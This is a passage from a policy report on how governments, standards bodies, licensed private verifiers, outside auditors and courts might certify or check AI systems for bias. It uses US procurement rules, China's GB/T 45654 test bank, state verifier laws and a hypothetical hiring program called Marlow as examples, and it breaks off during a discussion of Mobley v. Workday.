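An agency that wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the model, can ask about training, hidden instructions, content filters and the vendor's own bias tests. One example in the memo is testing pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo sets no metric or pass mark and does not require an outside assessor. The agency decides whether the documents are good enough, which ISO would call a second-party assessment because the agency is the customer.

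Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend these contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The executive order also lets vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement through disclosure. On its wording, a vendor could probably sell a model with a political slant if it made the slant clear to users.

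The penalties are more definite. Agencies should make the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The vendor then has to pay for taking the model out of service.

These rules could affect Marlow if it built its hiring program on a language model and sold it to a federal agency. The agency would have to ask about the model. It could also ask what Marlow had changed to comply with any other government's regulations, so Marlow might have to explain changes it made to meet the EU's rules on bias.

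The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, drafted a standard contract clause in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The first draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system followed the principles. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that a June revision removed those words, so contractors would have to ensure compliance rather than just make efforts to. The law firm notes that the developer may have no contract with the government and may not even know that an agency uses its model. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that the duty covers how a model is "developed and monitored", and that subcontractors would get clauses of their own. The clause was still a proposal when comments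 closed on 3 August.

### American tests for Chinese party narratives

CAISI has gone further than the buying rules by quantifying one kind of viewpoint slant. Its "CCP alignment score" measures how far a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Testers ask the model politically sensitive questions and check each answer against talking points on the subject. An answer that agrees with one of five talking points scores 20 per cent, and the model's score is the average over all the questions.

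In September 2025 CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models and four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate for DeepSeek V3.1 at 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

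CAISI (2025) then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. The model scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these scores directly with the earlier ones because the questions had changed. A certificate based on English answers alone would have missed most of the problem.

The tests show that a government can measure a specific slant and publish the result without anyone's permission. But they don't test neutrality, since a model that repeated every US government talking point could score zero. CAISI has no client to please, but it answers to the US government. It looks for Chinese narratives because Trump's AI Action Plan told it to assess Chinese models and foreign influence, and the commerce secretary greeted the DeepSeek report by announcing that "American AI dominates".

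American models may have the same fault to a lesser degree. Research described by Fortune (2026), including a paper in *Nature*, suggests that Chinese state content has influenced models built in the United States, but does not show that Beijing set out to manipulate their developers. Regular public scores for every large model would give buyers an alternative to developers' own figures, such as the 94 per cent for even-handedness that Anthropic reports for Claude. CAISI has not provided such scores, and its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include no narrative scores even for those Chinese models.

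### China's question bank

China has the most detailed public test of the three. Its standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks in training data and system outputs. Eight come under violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, or other grounds. The rest mostly concern commercial misconduct and individual rights.

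Providers build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with 50 or more for each ideological and discriminatory risk, and update it at least monthly. They also write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should not refuse.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
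| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, for each type such as text or images | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |

Under the third test, a developer can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The test's questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health, and the model has to answer them acceptably.

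The standard is a weak test of group disparity. The 90 per cent mark applies to all the risks together, so in a bank of 2,000 questions with 50 on gender, a model could give a sexist answer to all 50 and lose only about 2.5 percentage points. The assessor also judges each answer by itself. If a chatbot recommended lower salaries to women than to men with the same experience, the assessor might find each recommendation reasonable and miss the disparity.

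The letters GB/T mark the standard as recommended, but it supports a filing system that is compulsory for services able to shape public opinion. Providers file through local offices of the national internet regulator and must display their filing number, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* puts the total at 988 services by 30 June 2026, up from 796 four months earlier. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so hard.

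China's example supports the claim that a state can write a numerical test and connect it to permission to operate. But a public standard doesn't necessarily keep companies out of the drafting. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek are listed as drafting organisations, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

It also shows what a government can do with such a test. American procurement rules direct developers not to favour an ideology, while the Chinese standard penalises answers that violate the official one. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports an experiment in which Chinese models, asked about human rights or opposition movements in other countries, sometimes recited China's official positions instead. Kimi did this in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics and DeepSeek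 in about one in four. CEIAS blames China's content rules in general, not this standard, but a developer that trained its model to pass the question bank would have a strong reason to favour the party's position when in doubt.

### When the government changes its mind

A government's definition of bias can change when a new administration takes over, as happened in the United States. In May 2023, under President Biden, the EEOC published guidance that applied the four-fifths rule to AI hiring tools. In January 2025, soon after Trump took office, the agency removed the guidance from its website. Trump also dismissed two of the agency's commissioners before their terms ended, including Burrows, its former chair.

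In April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told all agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. In June the EEOC asked a court to dismiss its own case against Sheetz, a convenience store chain it had accused of using criminal record checks that excluded Black, Native American and multiracial applicants at higher rates. In September the agency told its staff to close, by the end of the month, complaints that rested only on unequal effects. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for recipients of federal money. The department's 2026 opinion against the Uniform Guidelines continued this policy.

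Suppose Marlow's program kept the same selection rates throughout this period. In 2024 its impact ratio of 0.70 could have prompted a federal investigation. By October 2025 an applicant who complained only about the gap in selection rates would probably have had to sue without the EEOC's help. If the EEOC had been issuing certificates, a 2024 certificate could have meant something quite different from a 2025 one.

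The rules for the government's own AI changed too. In March 2024 Biden's budget office told agencies to assess how certain systems affected equity and to reduce algorithmic discrimination. Trump's budget office replaced that memo in April 2025, keeping some of the safeguards but dropping the equity requirement, and in December it added the rules on ideological neutrality in a memo called M-26-04. In less than two years, the official concern moved from disparities between groups to viewpoint slant. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article on the 2024 and April 2025 memos, uses the term "intermediate instruments" for tools that turn broad principles into structures and procedures. Such tools are useful for certification because they are specific, but a budget director can replace a memo without a vote in Congress. M-26-04 will expire in December 2027 unless the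 director decides otherwise.

This objection has less force against older and more formal rules. Only Congress can repeal the disparate-impact rule in Title VII. The Uniform Guidelines lasted nearly fifty years under presidents of both parties. A government that wanted a stable bias standard could put the metric and the tolerable gap into a statute, though any mistake in them would then be slow to correct.

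### Free-speech limits on grading viewpoints

In the United States, the Constitution also limits what a public certifier could do about viewpoint slant. The trademark office refused to register the name of a rock band, The Slants, because it might disparage Asian Americans. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the refusal discriminated by viewpoint, and that registering a trademark does not make it government speech. If a federal office offered certificates of neutrality to all developers and refused one because of a chatbot's political opinions, the developer could make much the same argument.

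*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) supports the same conclusion. In that case, which concerned state laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court's majority wrote that a government may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. It is less certain whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do.

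Governments have more freedom when they spend their own money. An agency can insist on a neutral tool for its staff, just as it can choose textbooks for a military academy. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court ruled that the government may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the programme it pays for. Trump's order applies only to procurement, which is safer, and acknowledges that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. But it covers how companies *develop* a model, and they usually sell the same model to everyone. A vendor that could comply by using special settings for federal users would have a weaker objection than one that had to retrain its public product.

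CAISI's scores are probably safer still, because publishing an opinion of a model does not stop anyone from using the model. That would change if officials pressed banks or cloud companies to drop a developer with a bad score, because the Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce others into punishing speech on their behalf.

These First Amendment limits matter much less for a standard on group disparity. When Marlow's program turns down a job applicant, it makes a decision about a person, and employment law already covers such decisions. A public authority could therefore certify hiring programs with little First Amendment risk, but a court might strike down an official seal for politically neutral chatbots the first time a developer was refused one and sued.

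### What elections and courts can correct

Governments do change their definitions, but supporters of public standards can argue that people should be able to change a rule about fairness, and that when a public rule changes, opponents can at least see the change and contest it. Trump published his orders, and the next president can revoke them. Anyone harmed by an unlawful regulation can ask a court to strike it down. If a standards committee raised the gap it tolerates from 10 points to 20, most applicants would never hear of it.

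The American retreat offers some support for this. Title VII still allowed private lawsuits, and a man Sheetz had turned away asked the court to let him continue the case the EEOC was abandoning. State governments kept their own rules. In July 2025 the elected attorney general of Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, partly over claims that its AI lending model had unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. Vendors could also object to the GSA's clause, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) put their concerns on the public record.

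But governments do not always act in the open. The EEOC's instruction to close complaints came in an internal memo, which the public learned of through the press. The Justice Department repealed its regulations without first asking for comments. Executive Order 14319 expressly gives nobody a right to enforce it, so a user who thinks an agency has bought a slanted model cannot sue under it. Officials also may not use their power to inspect, as New York City's lax enforcement of its hiring-audit law shows. And the reply depends on free elections and independent courts, which China's standard does not have behind it.

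Elections are also a crude way to correct a fairness metric. Few people will choose a president because of how the EEOC calculates an impact ratio, but a candidate who wins on other issues can still change it. An independent agency might slow such changes, but the dismissals at the EEOC show how little a fixed term may protect its members. European equality bodies have somewhat better protection on paper. EU directives adopted in 2024 gave member states until June 2026 to guarantee these bodies' independence and provide them with enough staff and money.

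## The case for licensed private verifiers

A public authority has a better claim than a committee to decide how large a gap between men and women is too large, but it may be worse at measuring the gap. Companies update hiring software constantly, and many of the people who could test it work for its makers. Supporters of licensed verifiers would therefore have government choose the goal and private firms compete to check whether companies reach it.

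Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic call this arrangement "regulatory markets". They first described it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their longer article, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), argues that governments lack the technical skill to turn laws into tests for AI, and that standards bodies lack the democratic standing to make value choices.

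Bias is one of their main examples. ISO's 2021 technical report on the subject lists causes of bias and statistical measures of it. In court, such statistics are only part of the evidence, and the judges and juries who weigh them are ultimately accountable to the public. Hadfield and Clark call technical standard-setting "simply inappropriate as a method of regulating the phenomenon of discrimination". (Clark's employer would have to buy from any such market that covered its models, so he isn't a neutral party.)

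### How a regulatory market would work

A state that adopted the idea for hiring software would first set an outcome, either a principle or a number. Hadfield and Clark suggest the principle that hiring practices should have no unjustifiable disparate impact on protected groups. A state that preferred a number might require an impact ratio of at least 0.80, which Marlow's program, at 0.70, would fail.

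Firms that wanted to verify hiring software would then apply for a licence, and each would have to show that its method achieves the outcome. The state might give the firms several programs with known faults and see which faults they found. It would not tell them how to look, so one firm could test the software on a sample of job applications while another inspected the developers' training data.

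Marlow would have to buy from one of the licensed firms, but it could choose the cheapest or quickest and switch if it was unhappy. The state would hold all the firms to the same outcome, so they would not compete on how well they protected applicants, whereas kosher certifiers compete partly on how strict they are. Besides issuing certificates, the verifiers Hadfield and Clark imagine could write rules for their clients, sample the clients' decisions automatically and, with the government's permission, collect fines.

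Finally, the state would check the verifiers. It could take a random sample of decisions from each verifier's clients and see whether the programs met the required outcome in practice. If one firm's clients repeatedly failed to do so, the state could restrict, suspend or revoke its licence, and Marlow would have to find another verifier.

### Why competition could suit bias

The main argument for using a market is that it would encourage investment in better tools. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public employees will ever have the incentives or backing to invent tools that keep up with AI, even if governments hire good engineers. A firm that found a cheaper way to detect unfair rejections could sell it to every employer in the country. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI agents will greatly increase what small teams can do, and that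 competition between new private bodies would help society discover how best to use these agents.

Oversight might also become easier, because a government would inspect perhaps five or ten verifiers instead of a thousand companies, and each verifier would have a reason to report a rival that was cheating.

Licensing can also work when countries disagree about fairness. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven verifiers of face recognition systems. Three audit training data, three run statistical tests on the systems' results, and one asks panels of ordinary people to judge test cases, like a jury. Canada licenses all seven. Japan excludes the jury verifier because it doesn't trust that method, and the United Arab Emirates excludes the three data auditors for the same reason. A company that passes one of the statistical verifiers' tests can sell in all three countries, even if each country has set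 its own target for results across demographic groups. A single European or international standard would require the countries to agree on much more.

The same flexibility would help when a government changes its bias standard. If a new administration replaced selection rates with false negative rates, verifiers could recalculate the results using the same staff, software and access to clients, provided they could find out which rejected applicants had been suitable.

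But the authority to make the value choices would still come entirely from government. Hadfield and Clark mention both non-discrimination and demographic representation as possible goals for hiring, and a program could meet one and fail the other. If the legislature didn't choose between them, the choice would fall to whichever official approved the licences. Viewpoint slant would be even harder to handle, because an American state that kept a chatbot off the market until a licensed firm had found it neutral would face at least the same free-speech objections as a public certificate would.

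### What American states have passed

Several states have taken up the idea under the name "independent verification organisations". Most of their bills leave out parts of Hadfield and Clark's plan, and none of them makes verification compulsory.

| | Who chooses the verifiers | What a pass earns | Is bias covered? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Courts treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive | Not mentioned | Signed 9 September 2026; rules due by 1 January 2028 |
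| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | Supporting evidence in private lawsuits | Not named as a goal; the standards concern risk mitigation and preventing harm | Passed by the legislature in 2026 |
| Ohio, H.B. 628 | Attorney general | Presumption against liability | No; covers personal injury and property damage | Introduced in the 2025–26 session |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Left to the study | Signed in 2026; orders a feasibility study |

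California's bill had lost most of its force by the time it reached the governor. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version had the attorney general designate private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. Certifiers had to plan for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and "malign persuasion", but the list did not include discrimination. A later version, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, gave the job to a new state commission and provided for audits against an "advanced safety standard". Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the state's duty to write standards.

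The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to set criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them. Verifiers propose their own benchmarks and metrics. They may accept "reasonable market rates" from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

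An audit under SB 813 examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. State law prohibits employment discrimination, so a verifier could probably audit Marlow's precautions against bias. But no public body would have set an outcome for the verifier to check. The agency may suspend a verifier for conflicts of interest, false statements or doubtful competence, though it has no express duty to act if programs the verifier passed turn out to discriminate.

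The Ohio bill follows the original plan more closely. The General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, requires verifiers to propose measurable outcomes and targets. The attorney general must be satisfied that these are adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. If a verified system causes a material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent, the attorney general must revoke the verifier's licence, but may first allow it to correct the problem. A company with a verified system gets a presumption against liability that an injured person can overcome only with "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard of proof. The presumption would be little use to Marlow, because a woman who loses the chance of a job has not usually suffered personal injury or property damage in the ordinary sense.

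Connecticut chose a pilot, which a state university institute will evaluate. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes these laws and takes no money from AI companies, says the state will set the safety goals and verified products will earn both a seal and an advantage in court. Hadfield praised the pilot in Fathom's announcement as a working version of the idea.

The state bill that deals most directly with bias, New York's S 1169, takes a different approach. It targets algorithmic discrimination and requires independent audits of high-risk systems. The state Senate passed it and sent it to the Assembly in June, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). So the states choosing verifiers have not asked them to check for bias.

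Software companies opposed even California's reduced version. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Workday, complained the day after the August amendments that the bill set few minimum qualifications for verifiers. An applicant would not need experience of comparable audits, accreditation under a recognised system or independent validation of its methods. The alliance also objected that the bill didn't explain how to identify the standards that courts were to consider, and that every company might feel it had to buy a voluntary audit. It prefers international standards and companies' own impact assessments. Its members have an obvious interest in assessing themselves, but its point about qualifications is a good one, because a state's designation could make an incompetent verifier look trustworthy.

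### What assessors sell today

Companies that want an outside opinion can already buy one in the growing market for AI assurance. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted over 524 companies in this market in 2024, worth about £1 billion a year to the economy, and estimated that the figure could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to using AI. Independent assessors made up a fairly small part of the market. The roadmap is a plan for developing the market. It does not certify AI systems or give Marlow a fairness threshold to meet, and the government that issued it left office in 2026.

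IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards, offers the closest product to a bias certificate. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* describes a programme for certifying that AI systems meet ethical criteria on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The certificate attests to more than a company's good intentions, but customers can't tell from the term "algorithmic bias" which groups the assessor compared or how wide a gap it accepted. Marlow's customers would have to ask for the criteria and the results. IEEE also certifies professionals under the same name, so "CertifAIEd" could refer to either a person or an AI system.

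BSI, the British certifier, launched several AI assurance schemes in October 2026. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) lists schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management. A biometric test could compare error rates between groups, a common concern with face recognition. A performance test need not compare groups, and a risk-management scheme covers how a company handles its product. Singal describes none of the three as a bias certificate and mentions no fairness threshold.

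Some assessors check hiring software for bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) cites BABL AI, which sells third-party audits of automated employment tools. But the institute found that AI assurance is fragmented and largely ad hoc, and reported that supporters hope to improve it by turning it into a profession.

A government could help by certifying the people who do the work, the process they follow or the firms that employ them. People are probably the easiest to start with, because an examiner can test a candidate's knowledge of statistics and discrimination law before the field has settled on a method. To certify a process, someone must first decide what a good bias audit looks like. Certifying a firm also covers its finances and conflicts of interest, which matter most if clients choose the firm. Marlow's customers would learn something about the assessor from any of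 these certifications, but they would still need its findings to know how many suitable women the program turns away.

### The White House creates some customers

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

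This is good evidence of demand for outside assessors, at least when the president asks for them. It is weaker evidence of demand for bias checks, because the reported terms cover safety teams, auditors and internal controls, with no mention of bias. Good controls don't guarantee fair results, and neither does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The administration's own concern about bias is viewpoint slant, which it has addressed through its rules for the models that agencies buy.

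The Accord also leaves doubts about the auditors. In "Who audits the AI auditors?" (*Schellman CEO*), Desai (2026) argues that its terms contain a "giant loophole". She runs Schellman, an assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may do the work would probably bring it business. Under a licensing system, the licensing agency would audit the auditors.

### When verifiers gain from being strict

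The case for licensed private verifiers depends on whether they would compete on quality or on leniency. Marlow would like a quick pass, and the people a careless review would harm are not the verifier's customers, so someone other than Marlow has to notice and punish bad work.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this problem with a mathematical model of companies racing to build AI. Each verifier decides whether to pay for good tests or do almost nothing. Companies see this choice before deciding whether to take safety precautions. If the government pays every verifier the same fee, those that do almost nothing make more money, because good tests are expensive.

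Rewarding verifiers only for the unsafe companies they catch fails in the model. Companies behave well when they face a good verifier, so it catches nobody and earns nothing. Verifiers then stop investing in tests, and companies go back to taking risks. It works much better to pay verifiers by default and withhold the money when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught, because a verifier can then make a living from clients that have no faults to find.

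Some simple arithmetic shows how closely the government must watch. Suppose a verifier makes $100,000 from a superficial check of Marlow's program, and a proper check would cost it another $30,000. Carelessness pays unless the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty is greater than what the verifier gains by it:

- If the penalty is the $100,000 it made, the government must discover more than 30 per cent of careless checks.
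- If the penalty is a licence worth $1 million, discovering more than 3 per cent is enough.
- If Marlow would take its business elsewhere rather than face a proper check, carelessness gains the verifier the whole $100,000, and even with the licence at stake the government must discover more than 10 per cent.

Losing a licence is therefore a powerful threat, but clients' freedom to switch verifiers weakens it. Experimental evidence on who pays auditors supports this concern, and AI assessors are poorly placed to resist pressure from clients. Many are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Even a respected non-profit may need a developer's help. METR used $400,000 of computing credits paid for by OpenAI to investigate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, according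 to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that developers still pick their own outside assessors, and proposes a central body to accredit and fund those assessors.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that if only two or three companies build a kind of AI, the market can't support several competing verifiers, and losing one client could ruin a verifier. Hiring software has many more sellers, which makes it a better candidate for private verification than the largest AI models. But if one verifier became too dominant, the state couldn't revoke its licence without leaving most employers unable to use their software. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share and rules that make it easy to switch verifiers.

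They also give two examples of weak government oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the aviation regulator relied heavily on the company to certify its own aircraft and had far too little money to supervise it. A state that licensed verifiers to avoid paying for its own engineers might repeat the second mistake, because it would still need people who could tell a good bias test from a bad one.

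Legal protection can make the race to the bottom worse. If any valid pass helps a company in court, companies have a reason to seek the easiest one. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Such a system could also overlook the main ways AI causes harm, or the harms that affect people most. The group adds that New York City's law on hiring audits appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do.

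To avoid those failures, a licensing law would have to name the harms verifiers must look for, make them test the system in the setting where people use it, and withdraw a company's legal protection when the audit behind it was poor. It would also need tests that measure the right thing, which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls notoriously difficult. California's law does little to specify which bias harms verifiers must look for, though it lets a court give a weak audit little weight.

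Rejected applicants rarely learn how a program treated anyone else, so few could alert the state to a careless check. To reach even the 3 per cent in the example, a licensing agency would have to collect decisions from verifiers' clients and test those decisions itself. SB 813 requires verifiers to report each year on their methods and funding, but not on how the systems they passed have treated people.

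## The case for outside audits and courts instead of certificates

A licensing agency that collected decisions from verifiers' clients would already have much of the evidence it needed to find discrimination. Some critics of certification would use that evidence but get rid of the certificate. Outside auditors would publish disparities, and courts would judge them.

### Why a violation needs a judge

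Gornet and Maxwell (2024) make the argument most fully in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. They argue that a standard can specify how long a door must resist fire but not how much discrimination is acceptable.

Their argument starts with measurement. A fairness standard needs a metric, but different metrics can give conflicting results. COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending, penalised Black defendants by one measure and was fair by another. Even summarising error rates involves a choice. Suppose one face recognition system makes errors on 3 per cent of people in each of four groups, and another makes errors on 1 per cent in three groups and 9 per cent in the fourth. Both average 3 per cent, so a standard based on the average would not reveal the second system's high error rate for the fourth group. Comparing the best and worst groups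 would reveal it, but Gornet and Maxwell point out that small changes in the test can completely alter the result of that comparison.

A harmonised standard is supposed to show whether a product complies with the law, so its drafters will be inclined to set a threshold. A fairness threshold would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, which Gornet and Maxwell consider legally unacceptable. A company that met the threshold could also declare its system "fair enough" and stop improving it.

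They conclude that a regulator or a judge has to look at how someone used the system before deciding whether a score is acceptable, and whether it is even the right score. A standard can define the metrics and explain how to calculate them, but it should not specify which one matters most for hiring, how wide a gap is tolerable, or how much accuracy to give up to narrow it.

They also expect certificates to mislead. Marlow could advertise that its program is more precise for women than for men (83 per cent against 75) without mentioning the suitable women it rejects. If a standard listed precision as an approved measure, the advertisement would look more respectable. Consumers already misread the CE mark as a sign of quality, and they would probably take a mark covering fundamental rights as proof that a system respects those rights.

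The objection to thresholds is weaker than it looks, because a threshold can trigger an inquiry without deciding its outcome, as the four-fifths rule does. The objection is more serious for a European harmonised standard, because a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the AI Act. That presumption doesn't extend to equality law, so a rejected applicant could still sue.

Ho-Dac (2023), a volunteer expert on France's AI standards committee, argues in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* that harmonised standards should take fundamental rights into account because they are what high-risk AI mainly threatens. She adds that standards could teach engineers what the law requires of them. Gornet and Maxwell could agree with most of this, as they object only when a standards committee decides what counts as a violation.

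### What equality law leaves open

European equality law strengthens this argument. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) studied the case law of the EU's Court of Justice and national courts and found that the law "by design" has no fixed test for discrimination that a programmer could build into a system.

EU law treats a neutral-looking practice as indirect discrimination if it puts one sex, for example, at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Suppose a woman sues an employer that used Marlow's program to hire warehouse managers. The court has to settle three things:

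- **The comparison group.** It could compare women with men among everyone Marlow's program has scored, among this employer's applicants, or only among applicants with warehouse experience. A gap of 18 points in the first group might disappear in the third.
- **The harm.** Losing an interview is clearly a disadvantage. Appearing lower on a list that the recruiter read to the end might not be.
- **The justification.** If the program favours people who have worked nights, the court must ask whether the job requires it and whether a less harmful criterion would do.

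An assessor who tested the program before the sale could not know any of these answers, because they depend on the employer and the job.

Judges have also disagreed about how wide a gap must be to count. British law once protected people from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice said these figures did not appear to show a big enough difference, but a smaller gap might count if it persisted for years. The following year a majority of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found that this gap did count, but upheld the rule because the government had justified it.

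Wachter and her co-authors propose that courts start from a common statistical measure, conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant way. Women are 58 of the 98 applicants Marlow's program rejects (59 per cent) and 42 of the 102 it passes (41 per cent). A court could ask for the same figures among applicants with equal experience. It would still have to decide whether to adjust for experience at all, since women more often miss years of work to raise children.

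Courts are not always open about such choices. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compares fairness metrics with the reasoning of the Court of Justice and finds that the value judgements in both often remain implicit. But a judge has to give reasons, and the losing side can usually appeal.

A standard under the AI Act may also miss what a court would look at. *It's complicated* (2025) warns that standards can create "a false sense of safety" and points out that a committee writing a standard has to stay within the law the standard supports. If the law required tests of a system's input data but not of its decisions, the committee might not be able to add tests of decisions. Marlow might then follow the standard, train its program on well-balanced data and still turn away too many suitable women.

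### Audits without the company's consent

Someone still has to find the disparities. Unlike an assessor Marlow hires, researchers and journalists can choose their own questions and publish embarrassing answers, if they have access to the system.

Outside auditors can test language models most easily, because anyone can buy access to them. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, tested 22 models. He gave each one a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked it to choose the better candidate. He then swapped the names and asked again, so that a stronger CV could not explain the result. The test covered 70 professions and 30,800 choices.

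All 22 models favoured women. They chose the candidate with the woman's name 56.9 per cent of the time and the one with the man's name 43.1 per cent, a ratio of 0.76, which is below the four-fifths line. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and balanced which label went with which sex, the difference disappeared. When he asked the models to score each CV separately, women scored only negligibly higher.

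This last result supports Gornet and Maxwell's argument. The same model could be biased when one employer asks it to choose between two finalists but not when another uses it to score applicants one at a time, so a certificate for the model could not cover both uses. But Rozado gave the models invented candidates and simple instructions, which is not how a commercial hiring product works. His experiment also did not give any rejected applicant a legal case or require any developer to respond.

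An outside audit has more effect when someone can take the results to an authority. The Dutch finding against Facebook's job advertisements began when Global Witness, a campaign group, bought advertisements as any customer could, without asking Facebook to target men or women. The group then looked at the breakdown of the audience by sex that Facebook gives advertisers. A complaint based on these results led to the finding more than a year and a half later.

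The law gives outsiders some help. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington ruled that researchers would not commit a crime under the main federal hacking law by creating fake profiles on job sites to look for discrimination, even if the sites' terms forbade it. The sites can still close the researchers' accounts. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. Researchers could use this right to study how LinkedIn recommends jobs, but not to study Marlow, which sells its program to employers and is not a platform.

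### Where Mobley v. Workday stands

The most prominent American lawsuit over AI hiring software shows how much a court can do when nobody has collected the right data. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use software from Workday, a California company, and says that all of them rejected him. Some of the rejections in the case allegedly came within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026).

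A single rejection proves little about bias because most applications don't lead to offers. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. Mobley therefore needs evidence about groups of applicants, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) requires him to show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity by age.

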